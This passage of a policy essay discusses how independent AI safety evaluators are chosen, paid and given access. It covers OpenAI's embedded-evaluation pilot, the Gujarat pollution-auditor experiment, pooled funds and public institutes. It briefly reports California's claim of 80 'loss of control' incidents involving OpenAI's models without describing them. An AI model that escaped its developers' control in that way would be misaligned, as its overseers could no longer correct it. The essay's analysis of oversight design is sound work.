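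Apollo's terms forbid OpenAI from removing a finding just because it is unfavourable, but OpenAI may redact the evidence behind it. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain such conditions and limits an essential part of the pilot. Readers can then learn that information is missing, but they may not learn what it is.

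Critics compared these terms with Sam Altman's promise of "employee-like access". In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale complained that nobody gets access to OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work. She also said that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Transluce says that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

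Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, argued that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say on much of what the evaluators examine. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's first task was narrower than the survey of misalignment METR had proposed. Zvi noted that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its safety practices and commitments.

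OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Evaluators can ask to speak to employees outside the approved list and ask OpenAI for a formal statement about something they have learned informally. Zvi, though critical of the terms, called the evaluators credible and pointed out that nobody had forced OpenAI to give them access.

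Some restrictions are easier to defend than others. Slack messages contain personal and commercial information unrelated to safety, so a company might reasonably withhold them from a six-week pilot. Screening staff can also help independence if it uncovers conflicts of interest, although OpenAI could use the same power to reject a tough critic. The rule on unapproved employees is harder to justify, because an employee who wants to report a problem may not be on OpenAI's list, and involving OpenAI could expose her.

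OpenAI recently fired three employees who worked on safety, including Tomek Korbak, the technical contact for the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. According to Zvi, the stated reason was inappropriate sharing of information in an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they may lead other employees to tell evaluators less.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

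A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested what happens when companies no longer choose or pay their auditors. Since 1996, the state had required highly polluting plants to hire private auditors, who measured pollution three times a year and reported to the regulator. The rules already included safeguards. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to be recertified every two years, they could lose their certification for inaccurate reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

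Even so, an audit often cost less than taking the measurements properly would have, which suggests that auditors sometimes didn't take them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied 473 plants over two years. They randomly chose half the plants in each of two regions for a new system with four elements:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
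- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- A separate technical agency repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings without warning.
- In the second year, the auditor's pay also depended on accuracy, as measured by these rechecks.

The researchers arranged similar unannounced rechecks at some of the other plants to learn how honest ordinary audits were. Under the old system, auditors falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit in 29% of audits. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they attracted little attention. The new system made such false reports 80% less likely, a drop of 23 percentage points. Pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the plants with the highest readings, which faced the harshest penalties.

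Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement can't be due entirely to better auditors. But the researchers introduced all four elements as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. They found some evidence, from outside the randomised comparison, that paying for accuracy itself helped. They also cautioned that the results may not apply to other sectors.

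When a developer chooses and pays its evaluator, the arrangement resembles the old Gujarat system. An evaluator that wants more work has a similar reason to report a result just below a dangerous threshold. But a second team can't repeat a test of an unreleased model without the developer's permission, as it could visit a plant and measure the same pollutant. Gujarat could also close a plant, or cut off its water and electricity, for failing to submit an audit, whereas most AI developers still give evaluators access voluntarily.

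### Pooled funds and assigned evaluators

Koivula and Tlaie proposed a similar reform for AI, with a pooled fund run by an independent nonprofit. Leading developers would contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million each at 2025 levels. The fund would also rotate evaluators between companies and protect those who report interference.

The evidence from Gujarat supports having someone other than the client choose and pay the auditor. It gives less support to rotation alone, because auditors misreported pollution despite a three-year limit on working for the same client. A new auditor who depends on the client for work has the same incentive to misreport as the old one.

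The fund's cost is a reasonable objection. At those rates, five developers would contribute between $50 million and $250 million in total. By comparison, Anthropic alone expects to invest an average of at least $200 million a year in its partnership with Accenture. Gujarat's flat fee worked partly because it covered the full cost of an audit, so a fund that paid too little might reproduce the old problem. A voluntary fund would also lose money whenever a developer left in anger over a report, which mandatory fees would prevent.

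Pooled money would matter most for commercial evaluators such as Faculty, and much less for METR or Transluce. OpenAI doesn't pay METR or Transluce for assessments, but it still decides what they can see and what confidential material they must leave out. Rumman Chowdhury told Reuters that evaluators know, explicitly or implicitly, that they must give something up for privileged access. A fund would therefore need the power to set standard terms for access and publication, and a developer would have to accept those terms along with the evaluator it was assigned.

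Developers could object that random assignment would send them people who don't understand their systems. Pollution auditors do broadly the same work at every plant, but an expert in biological risk may know little about monitoring AI agents. Each acquisition also shrinks the pool of eligible evaluators. Suppose 12 evaluators qualify for the fund and four of them can assess a monitoring system. If a rival developer owns one of those four and another recently advised the company under assessment, only two remain, and the developer can easily guess who will come.

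Rechecks would need to be more frequent than in Gujarat. If each result has an independent 20% chance of a recheck, an auditor who falsifies ten readings has an 89% chance of facing at least one (1 − 0.8¹⁰). An AI evaluator that completes three assessments a year would have only a 49% chance. To reach 89%, a second team would have to recheck each assessment with about 52% probability, which would be expensive and expose more of the developer's secrets. Repeating a random part of every assessment would be cheaper, but the developer would have to keep the tested model available.

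### Public evaluators

Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that government agencies and academics can also act as evaluators. Developers can't buy a government institute, and it doesn't need their fees. A law could give it the right to see models and documents that private evaluators can only request.

A government institute would still compete with developers for scarce researchers, and its staff could hope to join a developer later. Public ownership also doesn't guarantee effective inspection. Gujarat's High Court brought in private auditors in 1996 because state inspections didn't seem to be enforcing the pollution rules.

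Ministers who set an institute's budget and appoint its head could also influence it much as a private owner would. A government may want its domestic developers to succeed, or may rely on their models. It may also have reasons to want a harsh result. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI around the time of the November agreements, and that its attorney general cited 80 incidents that he said showed a "loss of control". If a California agency also evaluated OpenAI's models, its findings could help the state win its case.

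A fixed term for the institute's head, a budget set several years ahead and a legal duty to publish would limit this influence. A government could also leave most evaluations to private organisations and have its institute recheck a random share, as the technical agency did in Gujarat. The institute would then need fewer experts, and a minister who wanted to change a result would also have to influence the private evaluator.
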